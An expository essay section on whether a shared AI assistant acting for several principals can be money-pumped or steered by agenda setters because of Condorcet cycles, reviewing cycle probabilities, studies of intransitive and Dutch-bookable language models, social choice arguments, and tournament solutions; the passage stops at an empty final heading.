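The rankings in the holiday example were chosen to form a circle. How vulnerable a real shared assistant is to traders and agenda setters depends on how often its principals' rankings form one too. It also depends on whether the assistant's language model has circular preferences of its own, which a trader could exploit even if the principals agreed about everything.

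### Circles by chance

Suppose each of three principals is equally likely to have any of the six possible rankings of plans A, B and C, whatever the others want. Of the 6 × 6 × 6 = 216 combinations, 12 produce a circle. The three rankings in the holiday example can be assigned to the principals in six ways, and so can the same three rankings with each one reversed. The chance of a circle is therefore 1 in 18, or 5.6 per cent.

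Social choice theorists call this assumption *impartial culture*. The chance of a cycle among three options rises to about 8.8 per cent as the number of voters grows. With many voters, the chance that no option beats all the others is about 18 per cent for four options, 49 per cent for ten and 91 per cent for a hundred.

These figures are high because impartial culture treats every comparison as a coin toss. Most populations lean one way or the other, and in a large vote even a slight lean decides the result. If 52 per cent of a population prefer A to B, a majority of three people picked at random will prefer A only 53 per cent of the time, but a majority of 10,001 almost always will. A large electorate will therefore rarely have a cycle unless the population it is drawn from has one too, while chance still has a large effect in a group of three.

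*Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (Liu, Long and colleagues, 2025) also considers a population in which chance plays no part. If every way of dividing that population among the six rankings is treated as equally likely, about 6 per cent of the divisions produce a cycle.

### Circles in real votes

In 2014 Adrian Van Deemen reviewed 37 studies covering 265 real elections and counted 25 cycles, or 9.4 per cent. Comparing this with the similar theoretical figure is misleading because many of these elections had more than three options, which should have made cycles more common. Researchers are also more likely to write about an election that contains a cycle than about one that doesn't.

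Nicolaus Tideman and Florenz Plassmann extracted 883 three-candidate contests from the ballots of 84 real elections and found cycles in only 0.7 per cent of the contests. Each contest had hundreds of voters, so the impartial culture model would predict cycles in nearly 9 per cent.

William Gehrlein, who spent decades calculating such probabilities, attributes the gap to how coherent a group's rankings are. Cycles become rarer as voters' rankings come closer to fitting a shared pattern, such as a line from left to right. They still occur in large electorates. Peter Kurrild-Klitgaard found one in a poll that asked Danish voters whom they wanted as prime minister.

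Small groups seem to have more of them. Andrew Myers, who runs an online voting service, analysed more than 10,000 non-political polls. About 17 per cent of those with at least ten voters had no Condorcet winner, compared with about 2 per cent of those with at least a hundred. (Draws can also leave a poll without a Condorcet winner, so some of these polls may not have had a circle.)

A shared assistant has even fewer principals than most of these polls had voters. But members of a household often share tastes, a budget and a calendar, so their rankings are more alike than strangers' are. The kind of decision probably matters more than the number of principals or how similar their rankings are. Dividing $900 among three people who each want more always produces a cycle, while setting the heating rarely does.

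### Long menus

An assistant can easily find a hundred flights, and a circle somewhere among that many options is likely. If 99 flights are divided into 33 separate groups of three, and there are three principals, each group avoids a circle with probability 17/18 under impartial culture, independently of the others. The chance that all 33 groups avoid one is (17/18)³³, or about 15 per cent, so the chance of a circle among the 99 flights is at least about 85 per cent. With 300 flights, it is at least about 99.7 per cent. The true figures are higher because flights from different groups can also form circles.

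Liu and colleagues prove a general result of this kind. Their voters are people who rank n responses from a language model. With three or more such people, the probability of at least one Condorcet cycle is at least

1 − c₁e^(−c₂n)

where c₁ and c₂ are positive constants. The term after the minus sign shrinks exponentially as n grows. They prove this under impartial culture and also under the *Luce model*, which allows some responses to be more popular than others. Each response has a weight. A person's top choice is a random draw in which each response's chance is proportional to its weight, the second choice is a draw from the rest, and so on. The weights must stay between fixed limits as n grows, and the constants then depend on those limits and on the number of people.

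Both versions assume that each person's ranking is an independent draw from the same distribution. This leaves out opposing camps and options that fit on a line. If an odd number of people vote on a thermostat with a hundred settings, no cycle arises when their rankings are single-peaked, meaning that each person likes a setting less the further it is from their favorite in either direction.

Even when there is a circle, an option outside it may beat all the others, as plan D did in the holiday example. Liu and colleagues give another case, in which each cell is the share of people who prefer the row's response to the column's:

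| | y₁ | y₂ | y₃ | y₄ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| y₁ | | 51% | 46% | 47% |
| y₂ | 49% | | 51% | 48% |
| y₃ | 54% | 49% | | 49% |
| y₄ | 53% | 52% | 51% | |

Majorities prefer y₁ to y₂, y₂ to y₃ and y₃ to y₁, but y₄ beats all three. An assistant that holds y₁ and considers one offer at a time is still at risk of exploitation, because a trader can leave y₄ out of the offers.

A Condorcet winner like y₄ also becomes rarer as the number of responses, n, grows, though far more slowly than circles become common. With three people, the chance that a Condorcet winner exists falls roughly in proportion to 1/√n, so having a hundred times as many responses makes it about ten times less likely. With an even number of people, or a large odd number, the chance falls roughly in proportion to 1/n. Liu and colleagues stress that the chance falls even if one response starts with a much larger weight than the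 rest.

That result describes the limit, but real menus are finite. Suppose three principals choose among 100 flights under the Luce model, and one flight has weight 100 while the others each have weight 1. Each principal ranks a given rival above the top-weighted flight with probability 1/101. At least two of the three do so with probability of about 0.0003, so the chance that any of the 99 rivals beats that flight by majority is below 3 per cent. A long menu does little harm if one option is clearly better than the rest. The danger is greatest when principals with different tastes choose among many options of similar quality.

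### Do language models go round in circles?

In older language models, circles seem to have been rare. Song, Jennings and Davis-Stober (2025), in *Benchmarking the Rationality of AI Decision Making Using the Transitivity Axiom*, gave ten versions of Meta's Llama 2 and Llama 3 a total of 60,000 choices between gambles. Some of the gambles came from a 1969 experiment in which Amos Tversky tempted people into circles. One set runs in small steps from a 7/24 chance of winning $5.00 to an 11/24 chance of winning $4.00. People may choose the larger prize when they compare neighbouring gambles, but the better odds when they compare the two ends. The researchers tested each model on 30 combinations of gambles and wording. They found substantial evidence of intransitive choice in only 11 cases across the ten models, all in versions tuned to chat or follow instructions. The models had to answer with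 a single token, roughly a word, so they could not reason first.

Studies of newer models have reached conflicting results about how consistent they are. *Revealed Rationality* (Andrews, 2026) reviews much of this research. Mazeika and colleagues (2025) found that larger models largely satisfy the axioms of expected utility, which include transitivity, but later stress tests by Ajayi and colleagues found substantial incoherence. Tak and colleagues (2026) tested four axioms, including transitivity, and found widespread violations, though models that reasoned longer did substantially better.

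Part of the disagreement may come from how researchers treat inconsistent answers. Mazeika and colleagues fitted a statistical model that assumes all the answers come from one underlying ordering, with some random noise. Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, tested this assumption on seven open-weight models. In each of four tasks, the models compared every pair of 50 items to choose the funnier joke, the person a runaway car should hit, the larger city, or the isotope with the longer half-life. The researchers varied the wording and the order of the two items.

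If one ordering plus independent noise produced the answers, they would satisfy *strong stochastic transitivity*. Under this condition, a model that picks A over B and B over C 80 per cent of the time each must pick A over C at least 80 per cent of the time. All seven models violated the condition on every task by more than noise could explain, even when the researchers held the wording and order fixed. A model that picked A over C only 70 per cent of the time would violate the condition without forming a circle, because it would still prefer A to C. Some violations did form circles, however. GPT-OSS 20B, for example, chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, the executive rather than an old woman, and the old woman rather than the athlete.

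Chawla and colleagues propose that such a model is in effect a group. In their account, each answer draws on one of several consistent orderings, and the cycle appears only when the answers are combined. They fitted up to five orderings per model and tested them on held-out pairs. The mixture of orderings usually predicted these choices at least as well as a single ordering. Its advantage was largest on the moral dilemmas and half-lives, and small or absent on the jokes and cities.

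The orderings can reflect confusion about facts rather than different values. In one ordering fitted to DeepSeek-R1 14B, Denver is the third-largest American city, while in the dominant one it is the 41st. It is actually the 19th. The researchers also note that correlated errors across comparisons could produce similar patterns, and that they have no independent evidence that the orderings exist inside the models.

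If they are right, asking a model the same question many times and taking the most common answer will not remove its cycles. Repetition cancels noise, but majority preferences can be circular even when each ordering is consistent, as happens with groups of principals. Some models had no such problem on some tasks. For example, Gemma 4 31B's answers to the moral dilemmas fitted a single ordering.

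### How much could a trader take?

To measure how much money a shopper could lose through cycles, and not just how many cycles there are, economists use the *money pump index*, which Federico Echenique, Sangmok Lee and Matthew Shum introduced in 2011. It divides the amount a trader could extract by the shopper's total spending. The consumer in the earlier example spent 20 and could lose 5, so the index is 25 per cent.

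Andrews notes that the index can jump when choices change only slightly, which makes it awkward for training models. A smoother alternative measures how far the consumer's budgets would have to shrink before the contradictions disappeared. The same consumer scores 0.78, and a perfectly consistent one scores 1. In a 2023 study by Chen and colleagues, GPT-3.5 averaged more than 0.997, better than human subjects in similar experiments. But its budgets covered only two goods, which leaves little room for contradictions.

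Models do much worse when they have to name prices for other people. In *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026) described a person's tastes to six models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. They asked each model 300 questions about flights, apartments and hotels, 15 times each. For some questions, the models had to give the most the person would pay for one item, and for others, how much the price of one offer would have to change to make it as good as another. If the person would pay $500 for one flight and $420 for another, and both cost $300, the second should need to be $80 cheaper to be as good as the first.

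No single set of dollar values could explain all of any model's answers. The best-fitting set was off by 2 to 6 per cent of the price for flights and apartments, and by 19 to 45 per cent for hotels. Depending on the model, the two kinds of question gave clearly different values in 20 to 42 of 48 comparisons, and favored opposite offers in one to six of them.

Ford and colleagues also checked whether going from A to C through another offer, B, was worth as much to a model as going directly. This comes close to a test for money pumps. Suppose an assistant would pay $30 to move from A to B and $20 to move from B to C, but values the direct move from A to C at only $40. If it would also accept $40 to go back, a trader could collect $50 for moving the assistant to C, pay it $40 to return to A, and keep $10. The values of the two routes clearly differed in 6 to 66 of 96 comparisons, depending on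 the model, but the difference rarely changed which offer was better.

A model's probabilities can also expose it to sure losses. Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, asked 15 models about the next day's return on a stock, putting each question in a separate session. One model gave probabilities of 0.4000 and 0.3833 to two neighbouring ranges of returns, and 0.8167 to the two ranges combined. At those prices, a trader could buy a bet that pays $1 on each range for a total of 78.33 cents, and sell a bet that pays $1 on the combined range for 81.67 cents. The bets cancel out, so the trader keeps 3.34 cents whatever the stock does.

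Such a trader can multiply the profit by raising the stakes, so *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) treats a Dutch book as a yes-or-no test. Andrews and Sarkar instead divide the guaranteed profit by the total stake. This share averaged from 0.2 per cent for GPT-OSS-120B to 20 per cent for Mistral Small 3.2, while the models' accuracy varied much less. Irrelevant remarks, such as a user's gut feeling that the probability was around 70 per cent, could raise GPT-OSS-120B's figure about tenfold. Averaging five answers to each question helped only a little, because the model gave the same answer all five times for 95 per cent of the questions.

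Andrews also cites 2025 work in which Alina Chadwick, Anson Kahng and Jens Kipper showed that inconsistent probabilities and circular preferences leave language models open to Dutch books and money pumps. They proposed correcting the models' outputs afterwards.

The percentages and dollar amounts above are calculated from models' answers. The models that Ford and colleagues tested named prices but bought nothing, and Andrews and Sarkar note that nobody could trade on the forecasts they collected. An agent that actually trades might do better, because it could notice that it was paying for something it had just sold, or worse, because someone trading against it could try many wordings and keep the one that worked.

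### Must a next-word predictor be exploitable?

Some researchers argue that these failures are unavoidable. *Strong hallucinations from negation and how to fix them* (2024) predicted that language models would be vulnerable to Dutch books, and reported that ChatGPT was, because it failed to recognise when two statements meant the same thing. Goldstein argues in *LLMs Can Never Be Ideally Rational* that no amount of further training will make these models coherent, because of how they choose their words.

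A language model assigns a probability to each possible next word, then outputs either the most probable word or one drawn at random according to those probabilities. Goldstein supposes that the model is uncertain which ranking of three actions to express, and that its answers to different questions consistently reflect this uncertainty.

| Ordering | Probability | A over B? | B over C? | C over A? |
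|---|---|---|---|---|
| A over B over C | 0.4 | yes | yes | no |
| B over C over A | 0.2 | no | yes | yes |
| C over A over B | 0.2 | yes | no | yes |
| C over B over A | 0.2 | no | no | yes |
| Probability of "yes" | | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |

If the model always gives the most probable answer, it picks A over B, B over C and C over A, and will pay a little for each swap. This is a Condorcet cycle with probabilities in place of votes. Five principals would produce the same result if two of them shared the first ordering.

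The example shows that such a model can be circular, but whether it is depends on which orderings it considers, not only on how many. Goldstein's stronger claim, that the model must be circular if it spreads its probability over enough orderings, does not follow. A model could spread its probability over all 512 single-peaked orderings of ten thermostat settings, and its most probable answers would still be transitive, provided no comparison was exactly tied.

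Goldstein has a better case against models that draw their answers at random, though one step of this argument also needs correcting. He says that any two orderings are enough to make such a model's choices intransitive. But if the orderings are A over B over C and A over C over B, the model always picks A over the other two, so its choices cannot form a cycle among all three. A trader can still take its money by repeatedly offering to swap B for C and C for B, because the model will sometimes pay for each swap.

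Goldstein also assumes that models will stay uncertain about such answers, because training penalises extreme predictions. The evidence for this is mixed. GPT-OSS-120B made inconsistent forecasts even though it nearly always repeated its forecasts exactly. Gemma 4 31B's moral choices fitted one ordering, but its choices between jokes fitted about three. A model that reasons before it answers can also score each plan and then name the higher-scoring one with near certainty. This may be why reasoning helped in Tak and colleagues' tests, although the scores could still change from one session to the next.

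Goldstein's argument covers a model that answers each question in a fresh session. He accepts that if the model can see its earlier answers, it can keep the later ones consistent with them, and this is the most practical way to avoid exploitation. Andrews and Sarkar found this kind of effect when they put all 14 questions about a stock to GPT-OSS-120B at once, and the guaranteed profit fell almost to zero. So an assistant is safer if it compares all the plans in one session than if separate copies of it handle separate offers. Goldstein suggests that people could use money pumps to take resources away from a dangerous AI system, but in a shared assistant the same weakness costs the principals money.

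### Agents that serve several users

Song, Chawla, Ford, Andrews and their colleagues all tested models in isolation. Tests with several users exist, but they measure other things. For example, Yang and colleagues' tasks set in advance whose wishes counted for more. A model can fail these tasks by losing track of the priorities, but a perfect score would not show how it combines the conflicting wishes of users with equal priority.

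Du's experiment did leave open how to combine preferences, but it had only two users, and two users with equal votes cannot produce a Condorcet cycle. Each step of the cycle would need a majority, which means both users, so each user's own ranking would have to be circular. If one user's vote counts for more, that user decides every comparison.

A direct test would need at least three principals with circular rankings, an agent with money to spend, and a trader who offers one plan at a time. It should also include a second group without circular rankings that receives the same offers. If the agent lost money for both groups, the likely cause would be the model's own inconsistency, but if it lost money only for the first group, the cause would be the principals' circular preferences. Repeating the test with and without a record of past trades would show how much that record protects the agent.

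## Must an agent acting for a group have transitive preferences?

A designer who wants to stop traders and agenda setters from exploiting the assistant might require its preferences to be transitive, as decision theorists usually require of a single person. Several economists have argued that this requirement makes little sense for a group. If they are right, an assistant with circular preferences may be representing its principals faithfully.

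### A group is not a person

The transitivity requirement goes back to Kenneth Arrow's 1950 article *A Difficulty in the Concept of Social Welfare*. Arrow considered a community in which majorities prefer A to B and B to C, and wrote that if we regard the community as rational, we must say it prefers A to C.

In *Social Choice, Democracy, and Free Markets*, Buchanan (1954) objected that calling a group rational or irrational gives it an "organic existence" apart from its members. *Individual Rationality in Social Choice*, a chapter of his 1962 book with Gordon Tullock, repeats the point, arguing that only individuals choose and that a group decision is whatever an agreed rule produces from their choices. Buchanan and Tullock saw no reason to expect or want order in the results.

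Denis (2017), in *The Austrians and the Arrow Impossibility Theorem*, replies that by rationality Arrow meant only that the group's choices form an ordering. We don't have to believe in a group mind to ask whether a voting rule's results form an ordering. This seems right, but it only shows that Arrow's question makes sense, not why the group's members should care about the answer.

Buchanan also thought circular group preferences could do some good, because they keep decisions provisional. In a later essay, which Econlib (2013) quotes, he wrote that a stable majority outcome would permanently impose the majority's will on the people it outvoted.

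The holiday example can support him. Suppose the three principals travel together every year, and each year the assistant books whichever plan a majority prefers to last year's. They get A, then C, then B. If they value their top, middle and last plans at 10, 6 and 0, as before, each principal gets a total of 16 over the three years. Booking A every year would give 30 to principal 1, 18 to principal 3 and nothing to principal 2. The principals benefit equally from the circle because they take each holiday before voting again, whereas in the money pump they pay for three changes and take only one holiday.

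Denis objects that a group can reconsider tomorrow even if today's ranking is transitive, since its information and tastes may change. But if they don't change, a group with a transitive majority ranking may book the same plan every year, and the person who dislikes it never gets a turn. Buchanan's worry is reasonable in that case, though the principals could also address it by agreeing to take turns.

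The mathematician Peter Fishburn went further than Buchanan in his 1970 paper *The Irrationality of Transitivity in Social Choice*. He called transitivity "unreasonable and untenable as a general desideratum" for groups, because it conflicts with majority rule. The two do conflict, but that alone doesn't settle which to give up. Kenneth May's 1952 theorem, the best-known argument for majority voting, covers a choice between two options, so it gives no reason to run three such votes and act on all the results.

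A compromise would be to allow circular group preferences but expect a group to become more coherent when its members do. Miller and Rachmilevitch (2012), in *A Behavioral Arrow Theorem*, show that no rule can guarantee even this while meeting Arrow's other conditions. Suppose principal 1 has circular preferences, B over A, C over B and A over C, while the other two keep their usual rankings. Majority voting then gives the transitive ranking C over B over A. If principal 1 switches to the transitive ranking A over B over C, the group's preferences under majority voting become circular.

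### What a circle costs and what it costs to remove one

*How Vicious Are Cycles of Intransitive Choice?* (Bar-Hillel and Margalit, 1988) accepts that transitivity is a strong requirement but denies that it always takes priority. The paper lists three penalties for violating it. One is that some preferences can't be inferred from others. An assistant that knows the majority prefers A to B and B to C still has to ask about A and C, and even with all three answers it doesn't know what to pick when every plan is available. The other two penalties are the money pump and the agenda setter's power. Bar-Hillel and Margalit regard all three as nuisances that a chooser should weigh against the drawbacks of avoiding them.

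A hiring rule from Amos Tversky shows how preferences can become circular. An employer prefers the more intelligent candidate but knows that IQ tests are imprecise, so if two scores differ by less than three points, the employer picks the candidate with more experience. Suppose three candidates have IQs of 115, 117 and 119, with seven, three and no years of experience. The employer prefers the first to the second and the second to the third on experience, but prefers the third to the first on IQ. Ranking everyone by IQ alone would remove the circle, but it would treat a two-point difference as meaningful. Working out exactly how many years of experience are worth one IQ point would also remove it, but that takes effort and the candidates are close anyway.

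People do sometimes choose this way. In 1954 May asked 62 college students to choose between imaginary marriage partners, two at a time.

| Candidate | Intelligence | Looks | Wealth |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | very intelligent | plain | well off |
| B | intelligent | very good looking | poor |
| C | fairly intelligent | good looking | rich |

The candidates' rankings on the three attributes match the three principals' rankings of the holiday plans. Seventeen students had circular preferences, and all 17 preferred A to B, B to C and C to A, as they would if they picked whoever was better on two of the three attributes. If the circles had been careless mistakes, equally likely to run in either direction, the chance of all 17 running this way would have been 1 in 131,072.

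The other 45 students ranked the candidates, and 21 of those students ranked them by intelligence. So most people presented with this problem either put one attribute first or traded the attributes off against each other. A group's assistant has a harder task, because the attributes it must weigh are the wishes of different people. Putting one person's wishes first would favor that principal, and trading wishes off would require comparing one person's disappointment with another's pleasure. This supports Bar-Hillel and Margalit's claim that removing a circle can be worse than keeping it.

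The harm from a circular group preference depends on how often someone can exploit it. An employer who fills one job is harmed once, but an assistant that accepts offers all year can lose money each time a series of trades brings it back to where it started. For such an assistant, even a remedy with serious drawbacks may be worth adopting.

### Circular choices that a trader cannot exploit

Some circular choices are sensible. Bar-Hillel and Margalit take their main example from the statistician Colin Blyth. Three runners race two at a time, and a gambler who backs the winner gets a fixed prize, say $100.

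| Race | Better bet | Chance of winning | Value of the bet |
|---|---|---|---|
| A against B | A | 55% | $55 |
| B against C | B | 60% | $60 |
| C against A | C | 65% | $65 |

The gambler should back A over B, B over C and C over A. A version of Blyth's example with scores in place of times shows how such a cycle can arise. A always scores 3. B scores 2 with 60 per cent probability and 5 otherwise, while C scores 1 with 40 per cent probability and 4 otherwise. The higher score wins, so A beats B 60 per cent of the time, B beats C 64 per cent of the time, and C beats A 60 per cent of the time.

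Suppose the gambler has bet on A in a race against B. A trader offers to switch the bet to C for a small fee, since C usually beats A. The gambler refuses because C isn't in the race. The trader could instead offer to replace B with C in the race and move the bet to C at the same time. That raises the value of the bet from $55 to $65, so the gambler would pay up to $10 for it. The next trade in the circle would be for a bet on B against C, but that bet is worth $5 less, at $60, so the gambler won't pay for it. The trading stops there because the gambler's preferences among the three bets are transitive.

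Because of the circle, whoever arranges the races can still influence who wins. In a knockout tournament, C has a 26 per cent chance of winning overall if C runs in the opening race, but about a 54 per cent chance if A and B run first and C races the winner.

Even when preferences between pairs are not circular, they can fail to show which option is best in a larger set. In another of Blyth's examples, A usually beats both B and C, and B usually beats C. But when all three run, C wins 38 per cent of the time, B 33 per cent and A 29 per cent. A gambler should therefore back A against either B or C alone, but C in the three-way race.

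Unlike the gambler's circle, the assistant's majority circle can be exploited. The gambler's return from backing C depends on the opponent, so C against A and C against B are different bets. Plan C is the same holiday whether the assistant gave up A or B to get it, and Principal 1 likes it least either way. After three swaps the assistant has the booking it started with, and the trader can begin again. Bar-Hillel and Margalit therefore put group choice in a different class from the races, since a group compares plans in pairs because it has adopted a procedure that does so, while a race is a comparison by nature.

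An exception is possible if the principals care about what they turned down. For instance, principal 2 might enjoy B less after giving up C for it than after giving up A. The assistant would then have to treat the two cases as different outcomes, as the gambler does with bets on the same runner in different races. It should do so only if its principals actually feel that way.

### From the group to its agent

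The fact that a group may have circular preferences doesn't by itself show that its agent may act on them. Bar-Hillel and Margalit consider a benevolent dictator who wants to give people the social program they would have chosen together. They suggest that if majority rule is justified for the group, it is also justified for someone who chooses unselfishly on the group's behalf. A shared AI assistant is in much the same position as this dictator.

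This is a good reason for the assistant to count votes, but a weaker reason to pay for every swap that wins a vote. A dictator who wants to do what the people would have chosen has to consider whether they would approve the whole series of swaps. If the assistant follows the majority on each pair of plans and pays three fees to get back to plan A, it produces a result that nobody in the group wants.

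Circular preferences also have different consequences for the group and its agent. Buchanan was writing about democracies, where votes may be years apart and people live under each policy before the next vote. An electorate has no joint bank account from which a trader could collect a fee each time it changed its mind. The assistant may have one, and it could repeat the same cycle of trades several times before anyone checked the statement. The argument that circular preferences invite exploitation therefore applies more strongly to the agent than to the group.

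In *The transitive core*, Nishimura (2012) similarly concludes that a measure of a person's welfare must not be circular, even if the person's preferences are. Suppose a helper choosing for someone with circular preferences treats every preferred swap as an improvement in their welfare. Moving the person from A to C, from C to B and from B back to A would then count as three improvements, although the person has exactly what they had before.

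Nishimura's rule counts x as at least as good as y only if both of these statements hold for every option z:

- If the person likes z at least as much as x, they also like z at least as much as y.
- If the person likes y at least as much as z, they also like x at least as much as z.

Nishimura also applies the rule to majority preferences. In the holiday example, it does not rank A above B, because the majority prefers C to A but doesn't prefer C to B. The other two comparisons fail for the same reason, so the rule leaves all three plans unranked. If everyone prefers a plan D to these three, the rule ranks D above them. An assistant that used this rule could say that moving to D would benefit the group, but not that moving from A to C would. If D sold out, the assistant would need another way to choose among A, B and C.

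The answer is different when the principals are acting as advisers. Bar-Hillel and Margalit give the example of a panel of doctors voting on a treatment for one patient. Only the patient's welfare matters, so the choice should perhaps meet the standards of individual choice. The same could apply to three colleagues who ask an assistant to pick the supplier that will save their company the most money. If their majorities form a circle, at least one majority must be wrong about the savings, and the assistant should look for the mistake. A circle among three people who want different holidays may involve no mistake.

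### Should the path matter?

Arrow argued for transitivity without treating the group as a person. In the 1963 edition of *Social Choice and Individual Values*, he argued that the final choice should not depend on the path the group takes to reach it. Principals can reasonably want this. If the assistant books C only because the seller of C wrote last, principal 1 can fairly ask why the order of the messages should have mattered.

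Full transitivity is more than Arrow needed for this purpose, because quasi-transitive preferences already make the choice independent of how the assistant splits the options into batches. Plott called this condition *path independence*. To state it exactly, let c(X) be the set of options that the assistant finds acceptable on menu X, and let X ∪ Y be the menu that combines X and Y. The condition is

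c(X ∪ Y) = c(c(X) ∪ c(Y))

A majority circle does not meet this condition. If the assistant follows the majority on every pair of plans, two ways of splitting the full menu give different results:

```
c({A, B, C}) = c(c({A, B}) ∪ c({C})) = c({A, C}) = {C}
c({A, B, C}) = c(c({A}) ∪ c({B, C})) = c({A, B}) = {A}
```

No rule for choosing among all three plans can make the assistant path-independent, because its pairwise choices already conflict. The assistant would have to reverse one of the three majority results or treat at least two of them as ties.

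Avoiding circles is not quite enough either. If a fourth principal joins with the same ranking as principal 1, a majority prefers A to B and B to C, but the group is tied between A and C. If the assistant compares A with B first, it eliminates B, and both A and C remain acceptable. If it compares B with C first, it eliminates C, and only A remains. The order of the comparisons could therefore lead the assistant to book C, although three of the four principals prefer B to C.

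Path independence also doesn't guarantee that an assistant is safe from traders. Suppose the assistant ranks plan A above plan B and treats plan C as tied with both, which makes its choices path-independent. If it agrees to any swap between tied plans, a trader can move it from A to C and from C to B for free, then charge it to return to A. To be safe, the assistant also has to keep its current plan when offered one that is tied with it.

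### Having circular preferences without trading on them

Bar-Hillel and Margalit end by distinguishing choices from preferences. They doubt that societies have preferences at all, and attribute the circle to majority rule as a way of choosing. This suggests that, for an AI agent, recording the majority relation is different from acting on it one pair at a time. An accurate record of what the three principals want has to include the circle. The assistant becomes exploitable when it treats each entry in that record as an instruction to swap whenever it can.

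Suppose the assistant knows all three plans, recognizes that the group's preferences are circular, and books A. It then refuses to pay for any swap among A, B and C. If principals 2 and 3 ask for C, it can explain that a majority would also prefer B to C and A to B. A trader can't charge it for a series of swaps that ends back at A, even though its record of the group's preferences is still circular.

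This assistant does not need a transitive ranking of its own. If it had booked C first, it would have kept C, so no single strict ranking of the plans describes what it would do in both cases. But its choice depends on which plan it books first, so whoever influences that booking can decide the outcome. The policy is also harder to follow when offers arrive one at a time, since the assistant may not recognise a circle until somebody offers it a plan it has already given up.

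The principals therefore have good reason to make a weaker demand than transitivity, namely that the assistant's choices, taken together, should not leave all of them worse off than necessary. Buchanan could accept this demand, because it comes from each individual's wishes and does not require the group to have a mind. In his 1963 reply, which Denis quotes, Arrow pointed out that Buchanan and Tullock themselves strongly emphasized the choice of a constitution. The principals could likewise agree on a rule for their assistant before they know which plans it will find. But if only A, B and C are available, any such rule will require the assistant to refuse what a majority wants.

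## Do tournament solutions and cycle-breaking rankings protect the agent?

An assistant that has its principals' rankings can work out every pairwise majority before it books anything, and then choose on the basis of all of them together. *Tournament solutions* do this using only the direction of each majority, and return a set of acceptable options. Cycle-breaking rules also use the margins, and ignore the weakest majority in each circle. (A *tournament* is a majority relation without draws, like a league in which each team plays every other once and every match has a winner.)

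### Five sets of acceptable options

In the four-option agenda example, x beats y and b, a beats x and y, b beats a, and y beats b. The same options can describe a trader's dealings with the holiday group, where x is plan A, b is plan B, a is plan C, and y is plan A with a fee of 1 per principal. With the values used earlier, the principals rank these four outcomes as in the agenda example, except that principals 2 and 3 swap places. A rule that accepts y would therefore let the group pay for plan A when it could have had it for free.

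Brandt, Brill and Harrenstein, in *Tournament Solutions*, compare eleven rules, including these five:

| Rule | What it returns | Result here |
|---|---|---|
| Top cycle | The smallest set whose members all beat every option outside it | x, y, a, b |
| Copeland set | The options that beat the most others | x, a |
| Uncovered set | The options that no other option covers | x, a, b |
| Banks set | The top option of every majority ranking that has no room for another option | x, a, b |
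| Bipartisan set | The options with a positive probability in the maximal lottery | x, a, b |

The top cycle keeps every option because any smaller set would leave out an option that beats one of its members. If a is in, b must be too, because b beats a. Then x and y must be in, because they beat b. The uncovered set drops y because x beats y and also beats b, the only option that y beats.

To find the Banks set, take some options whose majority results form a ranking, and add others for as long as the results still form one. The set contains every option that can end up on top. The final ranking can be a over x over y, x over y over b, or b over a, so the set contains a, x and b. It excludes y because x can be added above y over b. The bipartisan set contains the options that have positive probability in the *maximal lottery*, the probability distribution over options that no other distribution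 beats in expected margin when all majorities count as equally large. Here x, a and b get one third each. An option drawn from this lottery beats y two times out of three.

Felix Brandt and Christian Geist proved that a tournament solution always excludes Pareto-dominated options if and only if its choices always lie inside the uncovered set. The Copeland, Banks and bipartisan sets meet this condition. The top cycle does not, so an assistant that used it could agree to pay for plan A.

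An option is uncovered if it can reach every other option in at most two majority wins. For instance, if a beats x and y, and x beats b, then a reaches all three. *Explaining Tournament Solutions with Minimal Supports* (2025) shows that with m options, m − 1 majority results are enough to prove that an option is uncovered, so the assistant can defend its choice briefly. For a booking chosen from a hundred flights, it would need to cite 99 of the 4,950 results.

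### What an agenda setter can still reach

The top cycle contains exactly the options that a setter can obtain by ordering pairwise votes among sincere voters. If the voters look ahead and the setter announces the order beforehand, the possible outcomes are exactly the Banks set. The uncovered set is easier to compute and always contains the Banks set, so it gives a looser limit on those outcomes.

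*Who Controls the Agenda Controls the Polity* (Ali, Bernheim and colleagues, 2022) studies a setter who instead chooses each proposal after seeing the last vote. Its opening example has the same rankings as the four-option example here. Suppose the group's current option is x, there are three rounds, and the setter likes y best, then b, then a, then x. In each round the setter proposes their favorite among the options that beat the current one.

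- Round 1: the setter proposes a. If the principals accept, the later rounds will take them to b and then y. If they refuse, they will end at b. A majority prefers y to b, so a passes.
- Round 2: the setter proposes b. Accepting leads to y and refusing leads to b, so b passes.
- Round 3: the setter proposes y, which beats b.

The group starts with x and ends with y, although everyone prefers x. In the holiday version, a trader moves the principals from A to C to B and back to A, and charges them a fee, even though they foresee every step. The setter can always do this, given enough rounds, if for every option except the setter's favorite there is another that both the setter and a majority prefer. The result also requires a known last round. Ali and colleagues cite other work in which endless chances to reconsider severely limit the setter.

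An assistant that chooses from the whole menu at once doesn't need a series of votes, so anyone who wants to influence it has to change the menu.

### Adding and removing options

Brandt and Harrenstein (2009), in *Set-Rationalizable Choice and Self-Stability*, propose the condition that the set of chosen options should stay the same when an unchosen option disappears. They prove that a rule meets this condition exactly when a preference relation over sets of options can explain its choices. A companion condition is that if a rule chooses the same set from two menus, it should also choose that set from the two menus combined. A rule that meets both conditions is *stable*. Of the five rules, only the top cycle and the bipartisan set are stable.

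Suppose the assistant uses the Copeland set and the menu contains only plans A, B and C. Each beats one other, so all three are in the set. If the seller of plan A lists the same plan a second time at a slightly higher price, A and C each beat two options and B still beats only one. This useless listing removes B from the set. If the assistant picks at random from the set, plan A's chance rises from one third to a half.

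The uncovered and Banks sets resist that trick but not a more elaborate one. Suppose the majority results among the four options stay the same, x beats y only narrowly, and a fifth option e is added that beats x and loses to the rest. The assistant would never choose e, since a covers it. But y beats e and x doesn't, so x no longer covers y, and y joins both sets. The bipartisan set remains x, a and b.

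Stable rules can't narrow the choice very far. Brandt, Seedig and colleagues (2020) prove in *On the Structure of Stable Tournament Solutions* that no stable rule is more selective than the bipartisan set. If every majority is a coin toss, the bipartisan set contains half the options on average, while the top cycle, uncovered set and Banks set almost always contain every option once the menu is large. Real groups often have a Condorcet winner, however, and then all five rules return only that option.

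*The Banks Set and the Bipartisan Set May Be Disjoint* (2023) shows that these two tournament solutions sometimes have no option in common. So a designer who chooses between two reasonable rules may also be choosing what the agent books.

### How hard the sets are to compute

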